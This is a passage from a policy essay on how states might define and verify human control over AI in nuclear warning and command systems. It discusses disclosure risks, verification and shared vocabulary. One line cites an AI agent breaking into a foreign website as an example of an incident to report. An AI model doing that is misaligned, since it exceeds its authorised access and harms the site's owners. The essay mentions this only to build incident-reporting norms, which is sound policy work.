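Governments may have good reasons to leave the phrase undefined. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that states want to stay flexible while they are learning how to use a technology. Vague wording also makes agreement easier, and China might have refused a more detailed sentence in Lima. Some governments may want rivals to suspect that their response is partly automatic, because Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment suggests that such a threat can be harder to defy.

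But vagueness can also lead a rival to assume the worst, as B might when A's bombers move. A government can refuse to say when it would use nuclear weapons and still explain what it means by a "confirmed" warning.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also argues that people overstate the problem of rapid change, because armed forces adopt AI too slowly for an agreement to be out of date within months. Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models makes that less certain in the United States, but nuclear command systems have so far changed much more slowly than office software.

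### Secrets, and help for a rival

A safeguard can be less effective once a rival knows about it. If a state revealed that its officers always wait for radar confirmation, a rival would know which radars to jam before an attack. Explaining safeguards could also help a rival adopt AI sooner, because a general who has learned how to test a warning filter for false alarms may be more willing to use one.

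Governments have before now shared safety ideas without giving away designs. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, spoke publicly about the coded locks the United States was putting on nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. A government today could say that its officers see each sensor's data separately, without revealing how many sensors it has or how well they work. It could also refer to commercial AI standards and testing practices, which Perry World House notes are already partly public.

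Teaching a rival to test the AI in its nuclear warning system can make everyone safer if the rival is going to use AI anyway. But if its generals are holding back because they don't trust the software, the teaching could remove a useful restraint and speed adoption. Outsiders may not know which is true, so it makes sense to explain how AI fails before offering help to make it work better.

### Promises that nobody can check

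A government could lie even if the definition were precise. Saltini sees no simple way to verify that humans have the final say, and a false promise could make other states less careful than they would be with no promise.

A shared vocabulary can help even without verification. If state A moves its bombers by mistake, it wants state B to understand what happened, and B wants to avoid a war over an error, so both gain from using the same words. B would still need evidence that A was telling the truth, such as bombers returning to base, but it would not waste time wondering what the message meant. Verification matters more when a government could gain by breaking a promise, such as one never to use AI to choose nuclear targets.

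Some safeguards would also be easier to inspect than software. Pravda.Ru mentions one-way data links between intelligence systems and command centres, and mechanical locks that need two keys. With the owner's permission, an inspector could examine these without reading any code. They could help stop a machine from launching a weapon, but a person could still believe a wrong summary. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. To cover warning as well as launch, those agreements would also have to address what officers see and how long they have to decide.

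### Starting with less sensitive subjects

Officials could begin with subjects that reveal little about nuclear forces. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and left the details for talks in Shenzhen. Whoever sets up the channel will have to decide what counts as an incident and how to report whether a person has checked the software's output. They could practise on civilian cases, such as an AI agent that breaks into a foreign website, and later use the same terms for a false missile warning. They could also agree on how to confirm that a video of a leader is genuine.

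The talks may never get beyond the easy subjects. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have been consulting since 2010 and have produced a glossary, but they have not published a common definition of human control. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a date to apply their new terms to a hypothetical nuclear warning system.

Nuclear-armed states could also test whether they understand the words in the same way. An organiser could give officials from each state the example of countries A, B and C and ask them separately which ones keep a human in control. Nobody would have to reveal a secret. If the Americans accepted only A and the Russians accepted all three, both governments would learn that they disagree before a crisis.
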